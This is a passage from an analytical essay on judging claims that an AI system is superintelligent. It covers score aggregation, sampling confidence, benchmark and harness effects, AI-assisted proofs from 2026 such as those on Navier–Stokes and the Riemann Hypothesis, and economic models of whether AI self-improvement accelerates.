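| Arithmetic mean | (8 × 200 + 2 × 40) / 10 | 168 | Far above the best experts |
| Geometric mean | (200⁸ × 40²)^(1/10) | 145 | Above them, but not far above |
| Minimum | The lowest score | 40 | Well below them |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats these rules as settings of one formula:

*M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)*

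The scores are *s₁* to *sₙ*, and *p* controls how much a high score can make up for a low one. Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. The formula approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches zero, and the lowest score as *p* becomes very negative. Fourati recommends averaging the results from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1.

When Fourati applied the formula to the ten-domain scores, GPT-5's overall score fell from 58% on the arithmetic mean to 16% on the geometric mean. The lower figure depends heavily on how he handled one score. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, which would have made the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced it with a tiny positive number. Had he used 1%, the result would have been about 39%.

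*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a stricter test, in which a system must pass a threshold in every family of abilities. Its score in each family is its worst result on any of that family's sets of tests. This prevents strong results from offsetting weak ones, but it makes measurement error more serious. If a system that deserved to pass had an independent 2% chance of failing each of 100 families through measurement error, it would have an 87% chance of failing at least one.

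The best rule depends on what the testers want to know. If a job needs all ten abilities, the weakest one may limit performance on the whole job, so the minimum is informative. If people can take over the work in the two weak domains, the arithmetic mean may be a better guide to how useful the system is. But Bostrom's definition requires a system to excel in "practically every field", so the system in the table, which excels in only eight of ten, fails it whatever its average.

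Even a count depends on how the testers divide the domains. If they split each of the eight strong domains in two, the system leads in 16 of 18. Its geometric mean rises from 145 to 167, so the unchanged system now passes.

### What each side gets

The comparison also has to account for the resources each side uses. A system that solves a problem on only 1% of its attempts has about a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300 attempts. If the expert gets one attempt, it is misleading to report that the AI solved the problem and the expert didn't. Repeated attempts are reasonable when a computer can check the answers, as long as the tester counts the computing resources they use. If people pick out the good answer, the measured performance includes their work.

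A test result depends on both the model and its harness, the software that supplies tools, memory and retries. The experts the system is compared with should have their normal tools too.

Equal resources need not be identical, since models and people need different things to work. A tester could give both sides the same deadline or the same budget, and the choice can change the result. A system that finishes an expert's month of work in a day, at a thousand times the expert's fee, would beat the expert under the same deadline but not under the same budget. Both results may be worth knowing, and anyone who claims a system is superintelligent should specify which one the claim relies on.

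It is harder to decide whether the experts may use AI. If they may use the system under test, it can hardly beat them, because they can always submit its answer. At most, it can match their results without their help. Genewein and colleagues consider a similar definition, in which a superintelligence performs virtually the same with or without help from a large group of people. They reject it, partly because it could set a much higher standard and partly because people would still have to direct the system towards results they find worthwhile.

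### What 300 successes establish

Suppose a system passes all these hurdles on 300 tasks that testers have drawn at random from a defined population. It beats the best expert by the agreed margin every time. If *p* is the share of the whole population on which it would fail, the probability of a clean run is

*(1 − p)^300*

If a system fails on 1% of a population of tasks, the chance that it passes 300 tasks drawn at random is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Testers who see it pass all 300 can therefore say with 95% confidence that it fails on at most about 1% of the population, but not that it never fails.

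If a system fails none of the tasks in a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of tasks. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tasks without a failure. With 300 tasks, a single failure would raise the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

The remaining 1% of tasks could all be in one field. If negotiation makes up 1% of the tasks, a system that loses every negotiation still has about a 5% chance of passing every sampled task, because the sample may include no negotiations. The evidence about any single field is much weaker. If the testers spread 300 tasks evenly over 30 fields, each field gets ten, and ten successes show only that the system fails on at most about 26% of the tasks in that field.

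All of this assumes a random sample of independent tasks, but nobody has a list of the world's intellectual work to sample from. If testers pick only tasks that are easy to mark, their results cover only tasks of that kind. Three hundred versions of one puzzle may provide little more evidence than a single task, because they are not independent.

### Brilliant scores and silly errors

A short test can reveal a lot about a person because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who solves hard logic puzzles can usually follow a simple story. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that we shouldn't assume the same of AI. They expect it to combine superhuman ability in some areas with surprising errors that few humans would make, sometimes within a single area. On this view, an excellent IQ score doesn't show that a system is good at anything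 beyond IQ tests, and a ridiculous mistake doesn't show that it lacks outstanding general intelligence, since humans also have blind spots and would do badly in a dolphin's environment.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that general intelligence is one quantity. Any single score needs a list of tasks and a set of weights, and they argue that somebody else could always choose different, about equally plausible tasks and weights and get a very different result. The ten-domain example supports their argument. But their objection, like Riemer and Peter's objection to a single scale, is weaker against a strict claim of superintelligence, because a system that far surpassed the best people at every intellectual task would pass under any choice of weights.

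A company could also use their view to excuse every failure as mere strangeness. A reasonable compromise is to count an isolated slip as one failure in the sample, and an error that people can reproduce at will as a gap in the system's ability. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program that normally outplays top professionals. He used a weakness that another program had found by searching for it. Ordinary games would almost never have exposed the flaw. KataGo was still far better than Pelrine at Go as people usually play it, but a human could now beat it.

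## What record scores, proofs and contests establish

The strongest evidence for claims that an AI system is superintelligent dates from 2026 and comes mostly from puzzles and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers. Much of it concerns two OpenAI systems: GPT-6 Astra, which the company began to release on 3 September, and a more capable model that it was still using only internally that autumn.

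### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover the controls, rules and goal by experimenting. ARC Prize, which runs it, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The scores differ because ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's memory features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning Astra did.

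| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra in the adapter, even with its reasoning effort set to none, beat its own best Standard score by 34 points. Many news reports, including The Next Web's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement.

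OpenAI had already blamed Sol's low scores in July on the Standard harness, which neither retained the model's reasoning nor condensed long conversations (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). This seems a fair complaint, since people don't forget their reasoning between moves. The adapter score is probably the better guide to what Astra can do with its usual memory, and the Standard score is better for comparing companies.

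OpenAI concluded that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. ARC Prize called the result a step change in capability but declined to call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of the real world.

The choice of human opponents is a bigger problem for a claim of superintelligence. In the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline is the median among players who finished the level, and ARC Prize did not select its players for skill at puzzles. Astra can therefore learn small unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person, which is impressive, but this result does not compare it with the best players.

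### Tests that leak, break or run out

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, produced by Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Astra then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

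The early score was on the original 50 problems, and Astra's was on a revised set of 43. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes the revision, which addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A correct solution can be marked wrong if the answer key is wrong, so some of the rise may come from better marking, though surely not most of it.

Saturation is harder to fix than a faulty answer key. Tier 4 shows that Astra can solve nearly every problem of this kind, but it can't show how much further Astra's ability extends, because the exam has a maximum mark.

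Leaks are a danger for any test whose answers already exist. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes one defence, which is to report record scores only on task sets that the organisers do not make public. A problem thought to be unsolved may also already have an answer. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published.

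### Open problems at a fixed price

Erdős problems are questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) turns 68 of them into a benchmark. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of the problems, chose the 68 for their difficulty and importance from the 652 that were still unsolved in August 2026. A model gets one attempt at each, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

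Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. The other four models Epoch AI tested, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. These results are more informative than a list of successes because the test followed a fixed protocol. Adamczewski and Bloom argue in *FrontierMath Erdős* that earlier AI solutions to open problems did not amount to a systematic study.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups, and the number of problems it had solved rose from two to five. Across all attempts, Astra solved one of the original two problems in 6 of 6 attempts and the other in 4 of 4, so those successes weren't luck. It solved the three additional problems in only 4 of 10 attempts.

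The price of a successful attempt can also be misleading. The cheapest successful attempts on the five solved problems cost less than $1,600 in total. But Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all the attempts, including 172 attempts on problems that Astra never solved. That is about $44,000 per solved problem.

By 29 October the count had reached 17 of 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). This includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and many came from a large OpenAI release that month. The figures 2, 5 and 17 therefore measure different things, and only the 2 gives a success rate at a known price.

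Even that rate may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean is a large job in itself. An OpenAI model's 18-page solution to another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a theorem the solution relied on. A model could find the right idea and still run out of money while formalising it. But Bloom chose problems he found interesting, so 3% can't be taken as the share of all open mathematics that Astra can solve.

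### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians had wondered whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that smooth solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. The proof, presented in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, covers the case in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the prize rules allow. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it at once, exchanging 2.7 million messages and generating roughly 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They reached the proof after about 88 hours. Astra then spent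 17 hours writing and checking a version of the proof in Lean.

OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians in dispute with the company estimated it at about $15 million.

People steered the work by assigning some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that flows can break down. When agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to pass useful ideas between groups. Because the achievement depended on all of this, it would be a stretch to credit it to one model working alone.

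OpenAI had also had the agents work on every open Millennium problem and then concentrated on the most promising one. The whole effort used about 300 billion tokens, so well over half went to other problems. A success from such a search is real, but it doesn't show how often the system would solve a problem that someone else picked.

The two mathematicians in the dispute, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had been working on closely related equations with AI help. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on their unpublished drafts. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the work, but said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. If that data did help, the proof would be just as correct but weaker evidence of what the model can discover by itself.

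The result still bears on a very demanding standard of superintelligence, set by Genewein and colleagues, which requires a system to outperform a large, well-organised body of experts. The system answered a question that a whole field had failed to answer for decades, but this was one problem, in a subject where a computer can check the answer.

Mathematicians have responded favourably, but their judgement is incomplete. On the first day, Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave them confidence in the result. Gregory Eyink, a mathematical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, told Science News that he didn't think any person had completely verified the 166-page paper (*AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*). The Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle &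 fluid equations*. The institute's rules require a solution to have been published for at least two years and to be generally accepted before the institute considers it.

In October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compared the paper with the Lean code and found that they differ. For example, the paper claims a stronger estimate in one lemma than the code proves. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the team, still thinks the code contains a genuine solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The answer is therefore probably right, but the version that people can read may contain mistakes.

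### Checking a proof that nobody could have found

An answer can be much easier to check than to find. Finding the factors of 8,633 by trying each prime number in turn takes 24 divisions, the last of them by 89, but checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. A mathematical proof is also easier to check than to find, as long as it spells out every step.

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks proofs. It starts from basic axioms and accepts a step only if it follows from what came before, so it doesn't matter whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof, or how many attempts failed first. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts this software, which is strictly literal, with the fuzzy, statistical models whose work it checks.

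On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which he found with Claude, runs to 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

Volunteers first had to make sure that the code proves the right theorem, because Lean also accepts a valid proof of the wrong one. Experts had already vetted a statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. Dozens of people also compiled the code, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

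Using several checkers is a sensible precaution. In September the security firm Trail of Bits showed that a bug let Lean accept a tiny bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, put his confidence in the result at 98 or 99%, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

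This is excellent evidence that a person and an AI working together can now prove things no one had been able to prove, but weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood, though he wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps.

Other results from that autumn are at different stages of checking. On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed a Navier–Stokes breakdown with no outside force, but they had not yet released a data file that a key step needs. OpenAI also announced that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical footing of particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists accepted the proof on 10 November after checking that the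 Lean code matched the problem. The physicists don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not published. The other part of the problem, the "mass gap", remains open.

### 722 manuscripts and the missing failures

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model, and sorted them into 372 groups of related results. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). People have to judge the other results by reading them.

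OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Three withdrawals out of 722 don't establish a low error rate, because experts had had only one day to check the work. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but thinks some of those without a Lean proof may contain serious errors.

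Opinions of the collection vary, as does its quality. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them to him. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that one result, a weaker relative of the Riemann Hypothesis, would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Both could be right, since Bauerschmidt was judging some of the texts and Kontorovich a single result.

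OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and published the results it considered significant. The model's success rate may differ from 9% (372 divided by 4,000), because one group of results may answer several problems, and the company may have left out solutions it considered too minor. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands.

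The October release gave a total, but in August OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented only "a selection of ten results". According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success, but the company did not disclose how many. The announcement therefore doesn't show whether the system can solve most of the problems it tries, as ten solutions from 12 attempts would suggest, or only occasionally succeeds, as ten from 10,000 would suggest.

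Who chooses the questions matters too. Several mathematicians found some of the October problems so specific that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. Finding a good question is a mathematical skill, but a model that chooses its own questions may favour those it can answer.

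### Grind and grasp

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours is an enormous effort, and some readers may feel that success of this kind shouldn't count as intelligence. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, gives that feeling a precise form. A system has a better grasp of a task if it can reach the same result with less work. A system with a poor grasp can still succeed through "grind", at a high cost in work. In slightly simplified notation,

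*grasp(λ, w) = { q : W(q, λ) ≤ w }*

Here *q* is a level of performance, and *W(q, λ)* is the least work the system needs to reach it, given outside information of length at most *λ*. Grasp is therefore the set of performance levels the system can reach with at most *w* work.

Suppose a program searches for a secret string of 20 binary digits by trying candidates in order. In the worst case it needs 2^20 tests, or about a million. If someone reveals the first ten digits, it needs at most 1,024. A program that could work out the string from a pattern might need very few tests even without the hint, and would be much more capable at the task.

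The hint in this example shows why a comparison has to fix the outside information as well as the budget. In the Navier–Stokes project, the ideas that OpenAI's staff passed between groups of agents count as outside help if the "system" is one group, but as part of the system's work if it is the whole project. Sunehag advises choosing a boundary for the system and keeping to it.

The assessment also depends on how the tester measures work. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed about half as many moves per level as the human baseline, which is good grasp if work is measured in moves. The comparison is less favorable to Astra if work is measured in money. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game before bonuses, so the $18,817 cost of Astra's best run would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts.

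Needing a lot of computation to solve a problem doesn't refute a claim that a system is superintelligent, because Bostrom's definition sets no limit on resources. Human mathematicians had also spent decades on Navier–Stokes. But the computation needed per problem does limit how many problems a system can tackle. The October manuscripts are more impressive than the Navier–Stokes proof in this respect, since OpenAI says the average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro reasoning. That average presumably leaves out failed attempts, and including them could make the computation per solution much higher.

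### Tao's objection

The mathematician Terence Tao raised a different objection a few days before the Navier–Stokes announcement. According to Sunehag's summary, Tao argued that people work on such problems mainly to develop mathematical understanding, and that a solution from an autonomous system with vast computing power, whose process is hidden from the public, would add almost no value to mathematics.

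Hardly anyone had doubted the Riemann hypothesis before the proof, and Maynard said that mathematicians "really wanted to know why it was true". Alpöge admits he doesn't yet fully understand the parts of the proof that Claude worked out. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous to release a proof in that state. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge and argued that the work of understanding it can now begin.

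Early signs suggest that a machine's proof can help people. Sunehag cites a paper, posted the day after OpenAI's release, that used a language model to inspect the Lean code and build a further result on it. Another paper explained part of the construction more accessibly. By Sunehag's account, a proof improves human understanding when it gives readers ideas that reduce their work on related problems, and the amount of computation used to produce it doesn't determine whether it will.

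Tao's objection is mainly about the value of these results, and a proof that nobody understands is still evidence of an ability to prove things. But his objection also counts somewhat against a claim of superintelligence, because explaining an argument is part of a mathematician's work. The unreadable manuscripts and the mismatch between OpenAI's paper and its code suggest that the best humans still explain arguments better.

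### A contest without a proof checker

Medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean. In a column for News India Times, Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues that AI has advanced most where data are plentiful, feedback is quick and answers are clearly right or wrong. Cancer research needs experiments on living systems, which take years to respond regardless of the researcher's intelligence. If he is right, mathematics is an unusually favourable field for AI, and results there are a poor guide to how the same systems would do elsewhere.

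Some fields without proofs, such as persuasion, still allow a direct contest between AI systems and people. In June 2026 researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford compared AI systems with expert persuaders. They found that the AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money (Hackenburg et al., 2026, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*).

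For a level claim, this experiment is stronger than ARC-AGI-3 in one respect, because it compared the AI with human experts. Donations are also a good measure, since giving away money costs people more than telling a researcher they have changed their minds. A nearly threefold advantage could reasonably count as "far" above the professionals, although the AI's effect may still be small if theirs was.

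Debating and fundraising are only part of persuasion. A diplomat negotiating a treaty has to win over people who know the subject, have advisers and can walk away, so an AI's lead over canvassers is weak evidence of how it would compare with that diplomat. People can also find false arguments convincing, so the result is no evidence that the AI's judgement is better than an expert's.

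## When improvement speeds itself up: the mathematical condition

Economists have worked out how much one gain must speed up the next for progress to accelerate without extra staff or chips. Record scores and proofs don't show how large that effect is.

The mathematical condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If 1% more land lets a farm grow 0.4% more wheat, the elasticity is 0.4. If the elasticity is constant, it is an exponent for larger changes, so ten times the land would grow 10^0.4, or about 2.5, times as much wheat.

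### Jones's model of research

The economist Charles Jones published a model of research in 1995 that Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI. The quantity that grows is algorithmic efficiency, *A*. When it doubles, a model needs half as much training computation to reach the same capability. By one simple measure it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, because better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by that factor. In Jones's model,

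*yearly improvement in A = L^λ × A^(1 − β)*

*L* is the amount of research labour. Its elasticity, *λ*, is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The other exponent, 1 − *β*, is the elasticity of new improvements with respect to past ones. Past ideas can provide tools and understanding, but they also use up easy discoveries. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which helped a great deal but only works once. The faster ideas get harder to find, the larger *β* is.

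If *β* is 0.6, the elasticity with respect to past improvements is 0.4. A laboratory with an efficiency of 100 that is adding 50 a year would have a growth rate of 50%. When its efficiency reached 1,000, the same staff would be adding about 126 a year, but the growth rate would have fallen to about 13%.

The growth rate is the yearly improvement divided by *A*, so when *A* rises by 1%, the growth rate goes up only if the yearly improvement rises by more than 1%. The elasticity is the percentage rise in yearly improvement for each 1% rise in *A*. If it is above 1, the growth rate rises as *A* grows. At exactly 1 the growth rate is constant, which means growth is exponential, and below 1 it gradually falls.

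Cunningham and colleagues report that the elasticity is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, which have kept growing steadily only by continually increasing their research effort. Studies of software and AI algorithms also find that the effect of past ideas alone is below the threshold.

### Adding AI to the research staff

AI changes the model because it can do research too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how better AI systems in effect enlarge the research workforce, which then produces still better systems.

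Cunningham and colleagues break this loop into two links. Higher efficiency makes a model more capable, and a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms. The elasticities of the two links multiply. If 1% more efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and each 1% of capability raises the yearly improvement by 1.4%, then 1% more efficiency leads to 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7% more improvement through AI. Past ideas contribute their 0.4% as before, so the total elasticity is 1.1. With staff, chips and other outside inputs fixed, progress accelerates if

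*self-feedback + (efficiency's effect on capability × capability's effect on research) > 1*

where self-feedback is the elasticity from Jones's model. If capability's effect on research were 1.0 instead of 1.4, the total would be 0.9 and progress would slow down. The table shows what happens to the laboratory above under each total.

| Total elasticity | Yearly improvement when *A* = 100 | Yearly improvement when *A* = 1,000 | Growth rate when *A* = 1,000 |
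|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (no help from AI) | 50 | 126 | 13% |
| 0.9 | 50 | 397 | 40% |
| 1.0 | 50 | 500 | 50% |
| 1.1 | 50 | 629 | 63% |

Even a tenfold rise in efficiency raises the growth rate by only about 26% when the total is 1.1, and lowers it by about 21% when the total is 0.9. A laboratory just above the threshold and one just below it could therefore have similar records for years.

At a constant total of 1.1, the first tenfold gain in *A* takes 4.1 years and the second takes 3.3. At 0.9, they take 5.2 and 6.5 years, so the two paths eventually diverge. At 1.1 the intervals keep shrinking, and *A* would become infinite after 20 years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth in which capability becomes infinite in finite time. Real capability can't become infinite, so the total can't stay above 1 forever.

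Capability scales such as the ECI have no natural unit, but the choice of unit doesn't affect the condition's result for efficiency. If we measured capability by its square, the first link's elasticity would double from 0.5 to 1.0 and the second's would halve from 1.4 to 0.7, so their product would still be 0.7.

The links still need to be measured. Two of the paper's authors write in a METR research note that the most uncertain link is how much a rise in capability speeds up algorithmic progress. Their first attempt to apply the condition to real data, which they call "very loose", puts the total below the threshold for now.

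Under this condition, fully automating research would not be enough by itself to make improvement speed up. If AI did all the research, the research workforce would be the number of AI copies the laboratory's chips could run. If doubling efficiency doubles that number, the AI loop has an elasticity of *λ*, and the total is 1 − *β* + *λ*, which exceeds 1 only if *λ* is larger than *β*. With *β* at 0.6 and *λ* at 0.5, the total is 0.9, so improvement would still slow down.

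The pace of improvement could jump sharply first. If automation suddenly gave the laboratory ten times as many researchers, a *λ* of 0.5 would roughly triple its yearly improvement. An observer might reasonably call that an acceleration, but it would happen only once, and the growth rate would then start to fall.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

An epidemic spreads when each case causes more than one new case. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies a similar test to AI research and defines a reproduction number:

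*R = (research gain × share transmitted) / rate at which progress gets harder*

The research gain is how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research. The share transmitted is the part of that gain that survives review, testing, training and release and ends up in a better successor. For example, an improvement might raise research productivity by 6%, but half of that gain is lost because people can't review the AI's ideas fast enough, leaving 3%. If the same improvement makes further progress 2.5% harder, *R* is 3 / 2.5, or 1.2. A small gain grows over successive development cycles when *R* is above 1, as it is here, and shrinks when *R* is below 1.

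If there is no delay and efficiency is the quantity that grows, this is equivalent to the elasticity condition. *R* equals the elasticity of the AI loop divided by *β*, so the laboratory with a total of 1.1 has an *R* of 0.7 / 0.6, or about 1.17.

The formula for *R* doesn't include the speed of progress. A laboratory that doubles its pace by hiring people and buying chips benefits from each improvement sooner, but it also runs out of easy improvements sooner, and in Burtsev's basic model these effects cancel. A rich laboratory with an *R* of 0.8 could therefore outpace a poor one with an *R* of 1.2 for years, so the pace of progress alone doesn't show whether *R* exceeds 1. Extra chips might raise *R* somewhat in practice, for instance by letting a laboratory test more of the ideas its AI proposes, but we couldn't tell this from the pace alone either.

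AI's help can matter a great deal even when the loop's *R* is below 1. In one of Burtsev's simulations, a system with no feedback reaches AGI after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. A weak loop, with *R* below 1 throughout, shortens these times to about 21 and 74 years. The parameters are illustrative, so the dates are not forecasts.

Delay makes a strong loop hard to notice. An improvement can't help with later research until the laboratory has built it into a working successor. If *R* is 1.2 and this takes half a year, a small gain grows by at most 20% per cycle. It needs about 3.8 cycles to double, or 1.9 years. In general,

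*fastest possible growth rate of a small gain = ln(R) / delay*

More staff can bring a laboratory closer to this limit, but only a shorter cycle or a higher *R* can raise it. A gain of 2% would take nearly two years to become 4%, and a measurement with a 5% error would probably not detect the gain at either date. So a company could be right that its AI's improvement speeds itself up, yet be unable to show any acceleration.

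Burtsev also considers several laboratories that learn from each other. If each gain at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 of a further gain there and 0.4 at the other, each laboratory has an *R* of 0.7 on its own. But each gain produces 1.1 further gains in total, so the pair is above the threshold. A company that finds its own *R* is below the threshold therefore hasn't shown that the industry as a whole is below it.

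### Less work for the next improvement

Sunehag, who works at Google DeepMind, proposes a criterion for recursive self-improvement in a series of AI systems. Each system must help to produce the next, and the new system must then be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger improvement with the same work. This must continue from one generation to the next.

If a system needed 1,000 hours of work to produce a successor 10% better than itself, the successor meets the condition only if it can produce a further 10% improvement in less than 1,000 hours. Repeating the original improvement with less work doesn't count. Many technologies would pass that easier test, since repeating a known discovery usually takes less work than making it.

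If "comparable" means the same percentage gain in efficiency, this criterion is close to the elasticity condition, because a fixed team that needs less work for each gain also needs less time. A laboratory could test the criterion directly by giving the old and new systems the same kind of improvement task and recording the resources each one uses.

The laboratory would have to count human and machine work separately. Suppose one improvement takes 1,000 hours of human work and a million hours of chip time, while the next takes 500 hours of human work and four million hours of chip time. If people were the bottleneck, the second improvement could arrive in half the time, but it would cost about $8 million instead of $2.1 million, at $100 an hour for people and $2 an hour for chips.

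Progress can also speed up because more people and machines contribute. Sunehag cites GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. GitHub reported 7.38 billion saved changes in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Some public code becomes training data for later models, so this growth may help new models arrive sooner even if comparable improvements take more total work than before. Having more contributors could also explain the quicker Gemini releases that Kilpatrick pointed to.

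### What can break the loop

The elasticities can change as research advances, and a laboratory whose elasticities sum to 1.1 today might have a sum of 0.8 in two years. When the sum falls, it is usually because research needs several inputs and only some are growing.

Human judgement is one possible bottleneck. AI may be able to write code and run tests but lack the taste to choose a promising research direction. Tadepalli's model divides research into many tasks and gives a ceiling for the case in which AI does some of them with unlimited computing power:

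*maximum research output = human-only output / (share of tasks left to people)^(1/(1 − s))*

Here *s* measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. If AI does 90% of the tasks and people do the rest, output can reach at most ten times the human-only level when *s* is zero, and about 370 times that level at Tadepalli's baseline value of 0.61. People who agree on which tasks AI can do could therefore still disagree enormously about how much faster research could go, because they assume different values of *s*.

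Tadepalli finds that lasting acceleration needs two kinds of progress, and neither can make up for a lack of the other. AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, or those tasks will slow the research. It must also get more research done per unit of computing power on the tasks it already does, because otherwise the laboratory has to spread the same AI workforce over more and more tasks. In this model, acceleration can last even though AI never takes over every task, so the speed of automation matters more than whether it is ever complete.

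Data could also run short. Cunningham and colleagues cite an essay in which Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. If he is right, algorithms will stop improving when the data stops improving. They also cite a 2024 study that found most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the data they have, which suggests that data will not become a bottleneck. Some improvements to data, such as filtering out bad text, probably work only once. AI systems may be able to help produce others, such as new practice tasks for models.

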